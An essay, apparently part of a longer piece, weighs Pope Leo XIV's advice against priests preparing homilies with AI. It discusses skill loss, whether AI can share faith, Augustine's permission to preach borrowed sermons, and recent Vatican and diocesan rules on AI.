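Even an old priest has something new to learn each week. A Sunday passage comes round only every three years, and by then he may be in another parish, or his people may have other troubles. Most of the programmers who let AI handle the Trio library were experienced too, and they still learned less about it. An old priest who has AI write this Sunday's homily may keep his general skill and still not know what he thinks about the passage.

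Leo gave this reason to young and old priests alike. On this evidence, it applies best to those only a few years out of seminary, who are still learning to preach.

### Whether priests need the skill

Most people no longer do long division by hand, and few miss it. A priest might say the same about writing homilies. His parishioners need a good homily on Sunday, and they may not care whether he could have written it himself. If the skill's only purpose were to produce that text, and a model could always supply a good one, losing it would matter little to them.

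But a priest often has to speak about faith when he has no time to consult anything. A family may ask him to say a few words at a deathbed, or a teenager may ask after Mass why God allows earthquakes. He then has to draw on what he has already thought through, and many priests do most of that thinking while preparing the weekly homily. Leo's dismay at the priest who had not opened a book since the seminary rests on a similar idea.

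He also needs the skill in order to use AI well. Shen and Tamkin began their experiment worried that people who rely on AI may never learn to spot its mistakes, which they must be able to do to supervise it. A priest is responsible for what he preaches even if a model wrote it. He can look up an outright error of doctrine fairly easily, but he needs more practice to notice that a doctrinally sound homily misses the point of the passage, or that its cheerful ending will hurt a couple who have just lost a child.

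A priest can do without some parts of the skill, such as elegant prose, since Francis asked for plain words anyway. A priest who has good ideas but has always struggled to organize them would lose little by using a model to suggest an order. Close reading and a priest's knowledge of his people are much harder to replace, and he uses both all week.

### Time for prayer and the sick

Suppose a priest usually spends five hours on his Sunday homily. If a model drafts it in under a minute and he spends an hour checking and editing it, he has four hours left to pray or to visit people in hospital. The comparison with muscle implies that he will lose some of his skill, but not that his preaching is worth more than those visits. He might reasonably accept becoming a duller preacher to spend a few more hours each week with the dying.

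AI may save less time than it seems to, though. The programmers with AI did not finish significantly sooner, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes working out what to ask. AI can draft a homily much faster than that, but making it sound like the priest and fit the parish could take much of the morning. And if he follows the method the Church recommends, he already spends some of his five hours praying over the Gospel, and would be giving up that prayer to make time for other prayer.

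The priest decides whether to spend the spare hours at the hospital. If he really is short of time, he could hand over his paperwork first and lose no practice in preaching.

The case for using AI is much better in a single bad week. A priest with three funerals, a fever and a homily due in the morning might do more good by sleeping than by writing it himself. If he uses one AI draft a year, he still has more than fifty Sundays and feast days to practise, and Leo asked only for "a little" exercise.

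A priest who uses AI for one homily may find it hard to stop there. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that doing it alone feels harder the next time and AI becomes more tempting. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a similar cycle, which other researchers proposed after surveying 299 science and engineering students, in which handing work to AI weakens students' ability to do it alone and so makes them rely on AI more. Both explanations still need testing over months or years, but a priest can check for the effect himself by noticing whether the homily he writes the week after an AI draft feels harder to start.

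## The argument that AI can never share faith

Leo's other reason, which he ranked higher, was that a true homily shares the faith and AI will never be able to share it. In steps, the argument runs:

1. A true homily shares the faith.
2. Only someone who has faith can share it.
3. AI has no faith.
4. Therefore AI cannot give a true homily.

It follows that AI can never share faith, but this alone does not show that priests should not use it to write homilies. The priest gives the homily at Mass, whoever drafted it, and he presumably has faith. Leo's advice requires a further premise about how the words of a homily must relate to the priest who speaks them or to the people who hear them. Leo did not state one, though his remarks suggest three.

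Few people would dispute that today's AI has no faith, which Catholics understand as a gift from God and a free response to it. Leo's "never" also covers future AI. The liturgy specialist who wrote in The Conversation in 2023 said only that chatbots could not prepare a proper sermon "as of now". In *The Homily in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), Freitas, a theologian at the Catholic University of Portugal, considers what would change if a machine became conscious. He refuses to rule this out and admits that some current criticisms of AI may become outdated. But he argues that if a machine did become conscious, the Church would have to ask whether it was a person and could be a member, and that consciousness alone would not make it a preacher. Leo's "never" therefore rests on a belief about who can receive faith, which no engineering result could confirm or refute.

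### What sharing faith might require

Perhaps a speaker must believe what he says in order to share faith. This requirement would exclude the avatar that preached in Fürth, and also a priest who has lost his faith but still writes and gives good homilies. It would allow a believing priest to read out an AI draft, as long as he has read it carefully beforehand and believes it. If he hasn't read it, he can trust that it is probably orthodox, but he cannot yet believe what it says.

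A stricter requirement would be that the words come from the speaker's own experience. Leo XIV spoke of the priest's experience of having known and loved Jesus Christ, and added that priests must cultivate this continuously. An AI draft fails this requirement because nothing in it comes from the priest's life except what he typed in. But much good preaching would fail it too. A thirty-year-old priest has to preach about old age, and the Vatican's 2014 handbook allows him to preach a standard of holiness he has not reached. Leo himself went on to say that priests offer something that is not theirs.

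A milder version of the argument fits these cases better. It requires the priest to pray over the message and examine himself in light of it before he passes it on, whoever first wrote the words. This counts against a priest who reads out an AI draft after a quick check, but not against one who prays over the draft and changes it as a result.

Leo's advice may instead depend on whether a homily fits the congregation hearing it. Jerusha Neal, who teaches preaching at Duke Divinity School, argues in Salon's *Holy ghostwriter* (2025) that a text generator can never truly know its congregation or deliver a sermon to it as an act of love. Freitas adds that a language model favours the most probable wording, so a homily for a suburb of Luanda might reflect the concerns of a middle-class parish in Europe. He cites research in which AI text was nearly five times as likely as human text to contain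 broad generalisations. But that research was on summaries of scientific papers, so it is weak evidence about homilies.

A priest can make an AI homily fit his parish better by describing the parish in his request. But he should not include what people have told him in confidence, and that knowledge can shape how he speaks about debt or drinking even when he mentions nobody. Homilies from other sources can also fit badly. A visiting priest preaches to people he has never met, and a book of printed homilies contains nothing about any particular parish.

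The table applies these requirements to five cases, using the milder version of the one about experience.

| Case | Does the speaker believe it? | Has he made the message his own? | Does it fit the parish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An avatar preaches an AI text | No | No | Only as far as the organisers described the congregation |
| A believing priest reads out an AI draft he has barely checked | He trusts that it is sound | No | Only as far as he described the parish |
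| A believing priest prays over an AI draft and rewrites it | Yes | Probably | Yes, if he rewrites it with his people in mind |
| A believing priest reads out an ancient sermon he has studied | Yes | Probably | Poorly in places |
| A priest who has lost his faith reads out his own homily | No | No | Possibly very well |

The argument against a priest who believes but has barely checked his draft is strongest in the middle column. Two priests who have defended Leo's view in print focus on the same point.

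### Preaching as intimacy and as love

Fr Louis Cameli, a priest of the Archdiocese of Chicago, agreed with Leo in America Magazine in June 2026 but thought the pope's claim needed more development. A friend had told him about a Mass in another city where the priest read out a homily that was well organised and seemed accurate, but which the friend felt AI had written. Cameli then asked ChatGPT what Louis J. Cameli had to say about synodality, the Church's term for clergy and lay people listening to each other and deciding together how to go forward. In about a minute he had a three-page report, which he thought summarised his work more accurately than he could have done himself, so his argument does not depend on AI making mistakes.

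Cameli says that preaching conveys a person, Jesus Christ, from one believer to another. He quotes a motto that the Dominicans took from Thomas Aquinas, *contemplata aliis tradere*, which means handing on to others what one has contemplated. He also calls preaching an act of intimacy in which the preacher opens himself deeply to his people, but in public. Cameli thinks AI cannot sustain this combination of intimacy and public speech. He extends the argument to parents and teachers, who also pass on the faith.

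The motto requires a preacher to contemplate before he speaks, but not to choose the words himself. Cameli also quotes Paul, who told the Corinthians that he had handed on to them what he had received. Most scholars think that in one of the passages Cameli cites, about the Resurrection, Paul was repeating a formula he had learned from earlier Christians, which would mean that he shared his faith in other people's words.

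Cameli believes that parishioners know, at least by intuition, whether a priest believes what he is saying. The informal trials with AI sermons give some reason to doubt this, although they tested whether listeners could tell who wrote the text, not whether they could tell if the preacher believed it. Cameli's friend may also have been wrong, since plenty of priests write tidy, accurate homilies themselves and read them from the page. Cameli's main point holds anyway, because a priest can owe his people openness even if they would never notice its absence. It also fits the handbook's warning against turning a homily into personal testimony, provided that openness means letting his belief show rather than talking about himself.

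Morin, a priest who teaches at a seminary in Nebraska, goes further in *A Disembodied Gospel*, an essay in the Catholic magazine The Lamp. He refuses to use chatbots at all. He asks readers to imagine a chatbot that hears confessions. It is always patient, draws on the best Catholic moral theology and canon law, and has the local bishop's approval. He writes that every Catholic who knows the faith would still know that it could not replace a priest. He argues that the purpose of Christian life is communion in love, made possible by Christ's bodily sacrifice. In his view, sacraments pass on that love when people meet in person, and a chatbot has no body. Morin then applies the same reasoning to homilies.

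The comparison with confession supports a weaker conclusion than he wants. A priest who absolves a penitent recites a formula he did not write, and Catholics hold that the absolution is valid even if the priest is bored. The thought experiment is a good argument for having a human minister, but a priest still delivers a homily that AI drafted.

Morin also argues that a homily should be the priest's own work. He says that a clumsy homily by a caring priest can radiate love, and that even a lazy priest's bad homily gives the congregation something to forgive. But he thinks that a priest who uses AI to write a homily, or to help write it, no longer gives himself to his people, and that the homily becomes "an act of propaganda". That phrase is too harsh for a priest who believes every line, but Morin is right that effort can be part of a gift. A shop-bought birthday card can carry real affection,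 though most people would rather have a letter. Similarly, a priest who reads out an AI draft may be sharing his faith while giving his parishioners less of himself than he could.

### Preaching in borrowed words

Morin complains that such a priest delivers something he does not possess. Augustine, the bishop of Hippo in Roman North Africa, had an answer to a similar complaint about 1,600 years earlier, in the fourth book of *On Christian Doctrine*, his guide to interpreting and preaching Scripture. He was writing about men who speak well but cannot compose anything to say. They may memorise a wise and eloquent sermon by someone else and deliver it, he wrote in a chapter that appears in English as CCEL's *It is Permissible for a Preacher to Deliver to the People*, and nobody can blame them if they do so "without deception". (CCEL is an online library of Christian classics.)

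Augustine expected readers to object that the prophet Jeremiah had denounced people who steal God's words from each other. He replied that thieves take what does not belong to them, whereas the word of God belongs to everyone who obeys it. He thought the real thief was a preacher who speaks well and lives badly, even if he wrote the sermon himself. Augustine concluded that if a wicked but eloquent man writes a sermon for a good man who is not eloquent, the writer produces something that is not really his, and the preacher receives from another "what really belongs to himself".

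Augustine gave this permission only to men who cannot compose a sermon. Most priests can, even if the result is not brilliant, so the permission does not quite cover a priest who is tired on a Saturday evening.

Later authorities organised borrowing on a large scale. In 529 a council of bishops at Vaison, in southern Gaul, ruled that if a priest was too ill to preach, a deacon should read out a homily by one of the Church Fathers, the most respected early Christian writers. Late in the eighth century, Charlemagne had the monk Paul the Deacon compile a collection of the Fathers' sermons for the Church's year. Around 990 the English monk Ælfric began writing two series of homilies in Old English for other clergy to preach to people who knew no Latin.

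*An appreciative reflection on the use of artificial intelligence in sermon-making* (Brunsdon, 2026) describes a boom in sermon aids in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries. Preachers could consult lists of a word's meanings in the Bible, anthologies of quotations, and stories about virtuous people. The University of Paris had a system for mass-producing such books. Most of these books supplied material for a sermon and left the preacher to put it together, much as a priest might now ask a chatbot for an illustration.

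In 1547 Thomas Cranmer, the archbishop of Canterbury, published the Church of England's first *Book of Homilies*, a set of twelve, and the Crown ordered parish clergy to read one out every Sunday. Few of the clergy had a licence to preach, many had little training, and some still held the Catholic beliefs that Cranmer wanted to replace. Parishioners therefore heard approved doctrine whatever their minister believed, which is nearly the opposite of what Leo wants from a homily. Puritans later complained that a minister who only read out set texts was not preaching. But nobody could accuse him of deception, because everyone knew where the words came from.

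Ministers still borrow sermons. Brunsdon, a South African theologian in the Reformed tradition, recalls that when he served in congregations he owned more sermon aids than commentaries. He found books of ready-to-preach sermons invaluable in the early hours of Sunday morning. Augustine's permission reassured him somewhat, but he remained uneasy.

Congregations can be less forgiving when they find out that a sermon was borrowed. In 2021 the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, elected Ed Litton as its president. Soon afterwards, online videos compared parts of one of his sermons with a very similar one by his predecessor, J. D. Greear. Greear said he had given Litton permission to use the material, and Litton apologised for not crediting him. Both men believed what they preached. Critics objected mainly because Litton had let people think the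 words were his own.

Parishioners probably also assume that the priest wrote his homily, unless he tells them otherwise. A priest who preaches an AI draft without saying so is likely to break Augustine's condition. He could meet it by naming the source from the lectern, or by explaining in the parish newsletter that he sometimes preaches from AI drafts. Either would avoid the deception, but he would still need to make the message his own.

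### Whether the author has to believe

All these borrowed sermons had human authors, nearly all of them believers. Freitas considers this the decisive difference. He argues that Augustine assumed another believer had already thought the text through within the life of the Church, and that a language model is outside that life. Brunsdon, who is much more favorable to AI, also notes that theologians brought their own discernment to the older aids, while AI has neither faith nor conscience. But he concludes that a sermon's authenticity depends on how the preacher uses his resources, and he leaves preachers to consider whether a complete AI sermon should remain the exception.

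Brad East, a theologian at Abilene Christian University in Texas, argued in Christianity Today in 2023 that each human author gives the Church a distinct way of seeing Scripture. When he recites the Apostles' Creed, an early summary of belief, he takes on the words of earlier Christians to become more like them, not to save time or pass the words off as his own. Morin similarly thinks that reading a commentary can create a kind of distant communion with its author.

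A priest who reads out a sermon by John Chrysostom, a famous fourth-century preacher, can tell his people who Chrysostom was, and they can go home and read more of him. An AI draft has no such author for them to get to know, which is a loss. A defender of AI could reply that the model learned from thousands of believing authors, so their faith reaches the congregation in some form. But none of them wrote or approved the homily, and some would have disagreed with it.

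It is harder to show that the homily is false if no believer wrote it. Augustine let a good man preach a text written by a wicked one. This case is a problem for Freitas's reading of Augustine, because the writer denies by his will and actions what he has written. Augustine clearly preferred a believer to write for a believer, since then both speak what is their own. But he thought the wicked man's text truly belonged to the good preacher, who could make it his own by living in harmony with it.

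A language model differs even from the wicked writer, who understood his words and would have to answer to God for them. This difference seems to matter more for trust than for sharing faith. A priest may have good reason to check a machine's draft more carefully than one by Chrysostom. But once he has checked it and taken its message to heart, nothing in Augustine's account suggests that the machine's lack of faith prevents him from sharing his own.

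### The Donatist objection

Another objection draws on the Catholic belief that God can work through an unworthy priest. If so, he can presumably also work through a good priest with an unworthy text.

The belief took shape in a dispute in Roman North Africa. During the emperor Diocletian's persecution, which began in 303, officials demanded that Christians surrender their Scriptures, and some clergy did. Other Christians called them *traditores*, those who had handed over. The word comes from the same Latin verb that the Dominicans use in their motto for handing on the faith. A few years later, a group in Carthage refused to accept the new bishop, Caecilian, saying that a *traditor* had helped consecrate him. They elected a rival, and their movement became known as Donatism, after the rival's successor, Donatus.

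The Donatists held that clergy had to be free from such faults for their sacraments to be valid. This alarmed ordinary believers, who could not check every priest's record, let alone that of the bishop who had ordained him. Augustine spent years arguing against the Donatists, holding that the sacraments belong to Christ and that a bad minister cannot invalidate them.

The Vatican's *Catechism of the Catholic Church* still teaches that sacraments work *ex opere operato*, by the very fact that someone performs the action, whether or not the minister is personally holy. The American bishops' (USCCB) edition includes Augustine's comparison of a sacrament's power to light, which stays clean even when it passes through something dirty. White adds in *The Light of Christ* that the sacraments do not depend on the minister's supernatural faith either. If an unbelieving priest can consecrate the bread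 and wine, it may seem odd to demand faith from the source of his homily.

But the Church makes no such promise about preaching. The same Catechism, in the USCCB edition, limits the guarantee to the sacraments and warns that in many other acts, a minister's faults can make the Church's work less fruitful. In another chapter of his guide, *The Man Whose Life is in Harmony with His Teaching Will Teach* (CCEL's English edition), Augustine granted that bad men do good to many people by preaching the truth, but said they would do good to very many more if they lived as they preached. Listeners ask why such a man does not follow his own advice, and in despising him they learn to despise his message. A baby's baptism is valid whoever the priest is, but a homily on forgiveness may do less good if everyone knows that the priest has not spoken to his brother for ten years.

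Even a sacrament needs a minister who means to perform it. Catholic Answers' *Ex Opere Operato* gives the example of an actor who plays a priest and baptises another actor with real water and the right words. No baptism takes place, because he is only pretending. A machine that poured the water would fail for a similar reason, assuming it cannot intend to do what the Church does. A priest who reads out an AI draft does intend to preach, so this point again rules out an AI preacher but not a priest's use of an AI draft.

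Freitas gives a more general reply, distinguishing between what God may do in an exceptional case and what the Church should choose as a fitting way to preach. Augustine's conversion began when he heard a child's voice chanting "take up and read" and opened the Bible. God can evidently use almost anything, but it doesn't follow that parishes should replace the homily with a child's chant. A writer in The Christian Century takes a similar view of AI-generated prayers, accepting that the Holy Spirit is free to use them but insisting that a difference remains.

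The objection therefore succeeds only in part. An AI-drafted homily may really help parishioners, and its origin does not affect the validity of the Mass, but this gives a priest no reason to choose one. Augustine's reply to bad preachers is not much of a reason against it either, because he was worried about men whose conduct contradicts their words. A devout priest who uses an AI draft is not one of them, and writing his own text would not cure a hypocrite. Christian Today's *Should we listen to an AI sermon?* points out that people also write sermons from bad motives and without love for others.

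### Why better models do not answer the argument

Leo's argument applies even to AI homilies that are accurate and well written, so it would still apply if developers reduced the mistakes and blandness that critics often mention. Cameli thought ChatGPT's work was excellent. East allows that a chatbot may write a better sermon than the pastor, with better grammar and nicer phrases, and asks, "What of it?" He thinks God calls preachers to be faithful and does not judge them by their eloquence.

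Freitas tests the point with an imaginary system that can read the faces of a congregation, consult their life stories and adjust the homily as it speaks. He cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than human debaters in 64.4% of the relevant cases. He is willing to suppose that a machine could preach better than most priests, but he says a homily would still need someone who can answer for his words, regret a careless one and share the life of the people in front of him. A better model could partly answer Neal's complaint by fitting a homily more closely to a parish, but it could not believe or pray in the priest's place.

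So Fr Brendan McGuire could be right that chatbots do better than an unprepared priest, and Leo could be right too. Freitas suspects that AI homilies impress people partly because so much human preaching had already become generic and moralising.

Even if the argument is right, a parishioner may not learn or pray more after her priest's own dull homily than after a clear one from a machine. Freitas replies that the Church cannot judge a homily only by its effects. He adds that a text designed to please may only repeat listeners' own ideas in a nicer form. That is a fair worry about language models, which developers train partly on what users like, but popular human preachers are also tempted to please. Freitas limits his argument to a Catholic view. Christians who regard a sermon mainly as teaching will reasonably care more about results than Catholics, who treat the homily as part of worship.

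### What it leaves open about AI-assisted homilies

A priest who writes his own homily and asks a language model to check a date or criticise the ending can still share his faith in every sense discussed here. Freitas accepts this kind of help, which he calls assistance and which includes finding biblical references, comparing translations and making the writing more fluent. He calls it delegation when the model supplies the argument, the central images or the assessment of what the parish needs, and substitution when a machine takes the priest's place at Mass.

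Under this scheme, a priest who simply adopts an AI outline has delegated part of the homily, even if he writes every sentence. This may seem strict, since Freitas says preachers have long reused each other's outlines, but his concern is whether the priest has worked out for himself what the passage means for his congregation. A priest who compares an outline with his own notes and discards half of it probably has.

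Morin suspects that such careful use won't last. He accepts commentaries, podcasts and other people's homilies as aids because the priest still has to pray and think about what he finds in them. He concedes that a priest could perhaps use AI the same way but doubts he would, remarking that power and comfort have long been enemies of the priesthood. This prediction about how priests will behave may be right for many of them, but it does not follow from the claim that AI has no faith.

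An essay in National Catholic Reporter that supports Leo allows more AI-assisted preparation than Morin does. It compares AI with the chalices, printed books and microphones that priests use at Mass, which do nothing unless a person uses them. Priests use microphones without asking whether the engineers who designed them believed in God. The comparison works well for correcting a foreign priest's Italian but badly for choosing a theme, because a microphone does not suggest what to say.

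The hardest case is a priest who asks AI for a full draft and then prays over it, which Fr Mario Fernández Torres of Madrid seems willing to allow. The priest may come to sincerely mean every word. But he has already read the draft's interpretation of the Gospel passage, and he may never find out what he would have noticed without it. He could pray with the passage before asking for a draft, though by then he would have done most of the hard work of preparing his own homily.

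## What Leo and the bishops have said about AI in the Church

Leo published a longer warning about AI and human thought less than four weeks before his brief, unscripted remark to the priests of Rome. In May 2026 he signed an encyclical, a papal letter of high authority, on AI and human dignity. He has also encouraged people to use AI to spread the Gospel, which seems at odds with asking priests to keep it out of their homilies. Bishops in several countries have begun to make rules about AI, mostly on matters other than preaching.

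### What the Vatican had said before February

The Vatican's main text on AI before Leo's election was *Antiqua et nova*. Two Vatican departments, one for doctrine and the other for culture and education, issued this note in January 2025, under Pope Francis. It is written especially for people who pass on the faith, such as parents, teachers, priests and bishops, but it has no section on preaching.

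The two departments mainly argue that human intelligence belongs to a person who has a body, lives among other people and can seek truth and God. A program may perform some of the same tasks as a person, but in their view it does not think. This gives Leo's second reason some support in earlier teaching, because something that cannot think can hardly believe. The argument will not persuade readers who judge intelligence by performance, because its definition of intelligence excludes machines from the start.

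On education, they thought AI could help students by giving them individual support and quick feedback, so long as it did not displace the relationship between teacher and student. But they warned that heavy use could erode students' ability to do some things for themselves, which is close to Leo's first reason. They also complained that many programs supply answers instead of leading students to find or write their own.

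In November 2025, Leo directly linked AI with the Church's missionary work for the first time, according to Catholic News Service's *Pope Leo XIV urges Catholic technologists to spread the Gospel with AI* (2025). He did so in a message to the Builders AI Forum, a two-day meeting at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome. About 200 people had registered, including software engineers, investors, Catholic film-makers and bishops. A Jesuit read out the message, in which Leo described their shared mission as "to place technology at the service of evangelization" (bringing the Gospel to people). His examples were algorithms for Catholic education, tools for compassionate health care, and creative platforms that tell the Christian story.

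His message for the 60th World Communications Day, dated 24 January 2026, is much closer to what he told the priests. He accepted that AI can help with communication, but warned that people who avoid the effort of thinking for themselves and settle for what a machine compiles from statistics may weaken their mental, emotional and communication skills in the long run. He compared handing one's creativity and imagination to machines with burying one's talents. In the parable he was referring to, a master condemns a servant for burying the money entrusted to him instead of using it.

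The parable gives the argument about an unused brain a religious basis that it lacked in February. If the ability to think and write is a gift from God, a priest who lets it wither neglects a duty and loses a useful skill. But that doesn't settle which of his gifts he should use on a particular afternoon. A priest who lets AI draft a homily so that he can sit with a dying parishioner is still using his talents, though different ones.

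### Magnifica Humanitas on answers that come too easily

The Holy See Press Office's notice, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), gives the signing date as 15 May, exactly 135 years after Pope Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical about workers in the industrial age. Leo XIV released *Magnifica Humanitas* on 25 May. In a footnote to *Chapter Three*, he lists *Antiqua et nova* and his January message among the Church's earlier texts on AI. An encyclical carries more authority than a note from two departments, and much more than an aside to priests. But it teaches principles and doesn't specify which software a priest may use.

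Ascension Press' *5 Key Paragraphs from Pope Leo XIV's Magnifica Humanitas* begins with paragraph 99, where Leo writes that AI systems "merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence". The passage repeats the position of *Antiqua et nova* with more authority. It is also consistent with his February claim about faith, but it describes present systems, so it does not by itself justify his saying "never".

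The passages closest to the first reason are about education. In paragraph 139, which Vatican Observatory's *Encyclical Update Part 2* reprints, Leo writes that digital media encourage a culture of immediacy, which leaves people tired, bored and indifferent to "the effort required for seeking the truth". In paragraph 140 he calls education a long journey that needs patience. When people can get answers and summaries quickly and easily, he writes, they may lose the desire to ask questions. He also describes a "subtle temptation" that makes human thought seem superfluous just when people need it most. He had also used the word "temptation" in February, about preparing homilies with AI.

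Leo told the priests that they could lose an ability by not using it. In paragraph 140 of the encyclical, he worries instead that people will stop wanting to ask questions. A priest who has preached for thirty years may be in little danger of forgetting how to write a homily, but he could still lose interest in what Sunday's Gospel means once a chatbot gives him a good enough answer in seconds. Liu and colleagues found hints of something similar in short experiments, where people skipped more problems after losing access to AI.

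Leo was writing about education, mainly with young people in mind. *A Magnificent Purpose*, an essay on the encyclical and teaching, extends the point to adults. Its writer admits that even a grown man has to restrain himself to avoid being dazzled by AI, and expects young learners to find it much harder. A priest reading a chatbot's tidy explanation of a parable is in a similar position. He is already educated, but he returns to the passage with new people to preach to.

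Leo's remedy in the same paragraph is to learn to fast from AI. According to Global Catholic's commentary *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), he wants to protect young people's critical thinking and inner freedom. Catholics who fast give up food only for a time, so the image suggests limiting AI use rather than giving it up permanently. A priest could follow the advice by avoiding AI whenever he works on his homily, while still using it for the parish rota. He could also follow it by avoiding AI only for the first hour, while he reads the passage and prays, and later asking a language model to criticise his draft.

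In the passages on labour, Leo also warns that AI can deskill workers and confine them to rigid, repetitive tasks, Global Catholic reports. A priest who only checked and read out an AI-written homily would fit that description quite well. Leo takes from Plato the idea that people learn the deepest things only with time and effort, by striking ideas and experiences against each other like flints. A priest who follows the Church's method for preparing a homily does much the same when he brings the Gospel passage together with his own life and his parishioners' lives.

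Global Catholic's long commentary discusses what Leo wrote about work, education, children, finance and weapons, but cites no passage on homilies. The paragraphs on thinking and education are about learners, not preachers, and they support the reasoning behind Leo's February advice but don't repeat it. A Catholic could accept everything in paragraphs 139 and 140 and still think that a particular use of AI for a homily does no harm.

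The day after signing the encyclical, Leo set up a commission on AI that brings together seven Vatican bodies. Each coordinates it for a year in turn, starting with the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development under Cardinal Michael Czerny. The other members are the departments for doctrine, for culture and education, and for communication, along with the Pontifical Academy for Life and the pontifical academies of sciences and of social sciences. Neither the department for the clergy nor the department for divine worship, whose predecessor wrote the 2014 handbook on homilies, is a member. The commission could consult them, but its membership suggests that Leo did not create it with preaching in mind.

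### Rules that bishops have made

Several Church authorities made their own rules in 2026. In June the Diocese of Gurk, which covers Carinthia in southern Austria, printed a directive on AI in its official gazette (Diözese Gurk, 2026). In August the archbishop of Aracaju in north-eastern Brazil issued the rules on communications that Catholic World Report described. A regulation in the Diocese of Augsburg in Bavaria took effect on 1 October, according to *Bayernoffensive* (fxneumann, 2026), a weekly review on a German blog about data protection in churches.

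The Austrian bishops' conference followed in November with a framework for the whole country. The news agency Kathpress reproduces the bishops' press statement of 12 November on its page *Pfarrgemeinderatswahlen, KI-Regeln, Lebensschutz, Familien, Klimaschutz, Personalia*.

| Rules | Legal force | What they mean for preaching | Telling people about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diocese of Gurk, June | Binding on paid staff and volunteers in their work, until further notice | Preaching not named. Research and outlines allowed, but only administrative support for the pastoral mission | Required for AI-generated or heavily altered images, sound and video. Strongly advised for text published unchanged |
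| Archdiocese of Aracaju, August | The archbishop's guidelines, addressed to clergy and laity | Rules on communications, not on homilies as such | AI content must be true to a person's appearance, voice and statements |
| Diocese of Augsburg, October | A regulation for diocesan staff | Only approved systems, with a list of permitted purposes for freely available ones | Treats the diocese's mission as a matter of public interest under EU labelling rules |
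| Austrian bishops' conference, November | Adopted, and due to apply once printed in the conference's gazette | AI may only support preaching | No duty mentioned in the press statement |

The Gurk directive is the most detailed of these about everyday use. Staff may use AI for research, brainstorming, outlines and translation, to summarise long texts that are not confidential, and to write neutral texts such as event notices and checklists. They may use only systems listed on the diocese's intranet, and they must complete training and check everything the AI produces. Because AI consumes energy, the diocese also asks them to use it only where it brings a real benefit.

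The diocese's permission to write event notices with AI does not cover homilies, which are hardly neutral texts. It is less clear whether a priest may outline a homily with AI. The diocese allows staff to make outlines this way, but it also states that AI may never replace the basic pastoral mission and may at most support it administratively. If preaching belongs to that mission, as most priests would surely say, even asking a chatbot to criticise a draft goes beyond administrative support. The diocese calls the directive open and provisional, so a later version could clarify this.

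Its rules on data have a more definite effect. Staff may not enter personal data, including names, health information and religious beliefs, into systems such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A priest in Carinthia therefore could not type in the story of a parishioner he had visited in hospital if the details would identify the person, as almost any detail would in a village. The rule protects parishioners, but it also leaves a language model with less to work with, so a homily it drafts will fit the parish less well.

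The diocese also forbids staff to copy longer passages of AI text word for word. This rule appears under copyright, because a model may reproduce someone else's protected work. Taken literally, it would stop a priest from reading out an unedited AI draft, but given its purpose, he could argue that it applies only if the draft might reproduce such work.

None of these labelling duties clearly covers a homily spoken at Mass. The Gurk advice follows the European Union's AI Act and concerns AI texts that staff publish unchanged, such as a homily on the parish website. The Act requires a label on AI text published to inform people about matters of public interest, except where a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The Augsburg regulation counts the Church's mission as a matter of public interest, which brings such texts closer to the Act's scope. A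 priest who had carefully checked his AI draft would still probably fall within the exception. His reason to tell his parishioners would have to come from Augustine's condition that a preacher must not deceive, rather than from European law.

The archbishop of Aracaju, Josafá Menezes da Silva, based his document on AI mainly on Leo's January message and encyclical, *Antiqua et nova*, and a reflection by the head of communications for the Archdiocese of Naples. He addressed it to priests and deacons, among others. Catholic World Report calls it both "rules" and "guidelines", so its exact legal force is uncertain. He requires AI content to be true to what a person has said, which would clearly rule out a fake video of a priest preaching, but not a priest reading an AI draft at Mass, because he does say the words. It would be harder for a parish to justify posting the same text as the priest's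 own reflections.

### The Austrian bishops' limit on preaching

The core provision of the Austrian bishops' framework is that the use of AI in the sacraments, preaching, liturgy or pastoral care "may only be supportive", as translated in Catholic World Report's *Austrian bishops adopt first rules for AI in the Church* (2026). The bishops reject any use of AI to replace human relationships, pastoral conversations, community or rituals.

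The word translated as "preaching" is the German *Verkündigung*, or proclamation, which is broader than the homily and can include teaching children the faith. It clearly covers homilies, so Austrian priests cannot easily claim that the rule does not apply to them.

How much the bishops' limit restrains priests depends on what "supportive" means. A priest who looks up a Greek word or asks for criticism of his own draft is plainly using AI for support, but one who reads out a homily written entirely by AI is not, on any ordinary understanding of the word. A defender could point out that the bishops list relationships, conversations, community and rituals as the things AI may not replace, but do not mention the preacher's own writing, and that the priest still delivers the homily himself. The better reading is that AI must also be supportive in work the list doesn't mention, including writing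 homilies.

The Austrian bishops' framework is more lenient than Leo's advice because it accepts help from AI, though not replacement by it. It is also firmer, because the bishops mean this provision as a rule. Leo spoke against preparing homilies "with" AI, which taken literally covers help as well as drafting, but he left each priest free to decide.

It is less certain that the framework binds every priest in the country. Under canon 455 of the *Code of Canon Law*, a bishops' conference can issue a binding decree only where Church law or the Holy See has given it the power, and Rome must review the decree first. Otherwise each bishop keeps his own authority over the matter. The press statement mentions no review in Rome and says only that the framework will apply once it appears in the conference's gazette. A bishop could settle the question by adopting the framework for his diocese, so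 a priest who wants to be sure would need to ask whether his own bishop has done so.

The framework requires every bishop to appoint a person responsible for AI. These officers will meet in a national working group with specialists in data protection, information technology and theological ethics. They could usefully start by clarifying what "supportive" means. They will also have to reconcile the framework with the directive from Gurk, an Austrian diocese that allows AI to give the pastoral mission only administrative support.

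The bishops set this limit even though they were open to AI. In November 2025 they had set up a working group on AI under Hermann Glettler, the bishop of Innsbruck. According to Katholische Kirche Steiermark's *Arbeitsgruppe zur Künstlichen Intelligenz eingerichtet*, he wanted the Church to use AI actively and not merely react to it, and expected it to matter in many pastoral questions as well as in administration.

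The rule received far less attention than Leo's advice had. Kathpress' *Lackner* reports that even at the press conference in Salzburg, public interest centred on the election of a new general secretary.

### The American task force

The bishops of the United States set up a task force on AI in September 2026, after meeting AI experts and representatives of technology companies. They made Bishop Oscar Cantú of San José, in Silicon Valley, its chairman. On 18 November he updated his fellow bishops at their meeting in Baltimore. The task force planned to offer bishops training on AI, work with Catholic universities on education about it, and press for safeguards in public policy, according to Catholic World Report's *U.S. bishops hear update on Church’s efforts to address AI* (2026).

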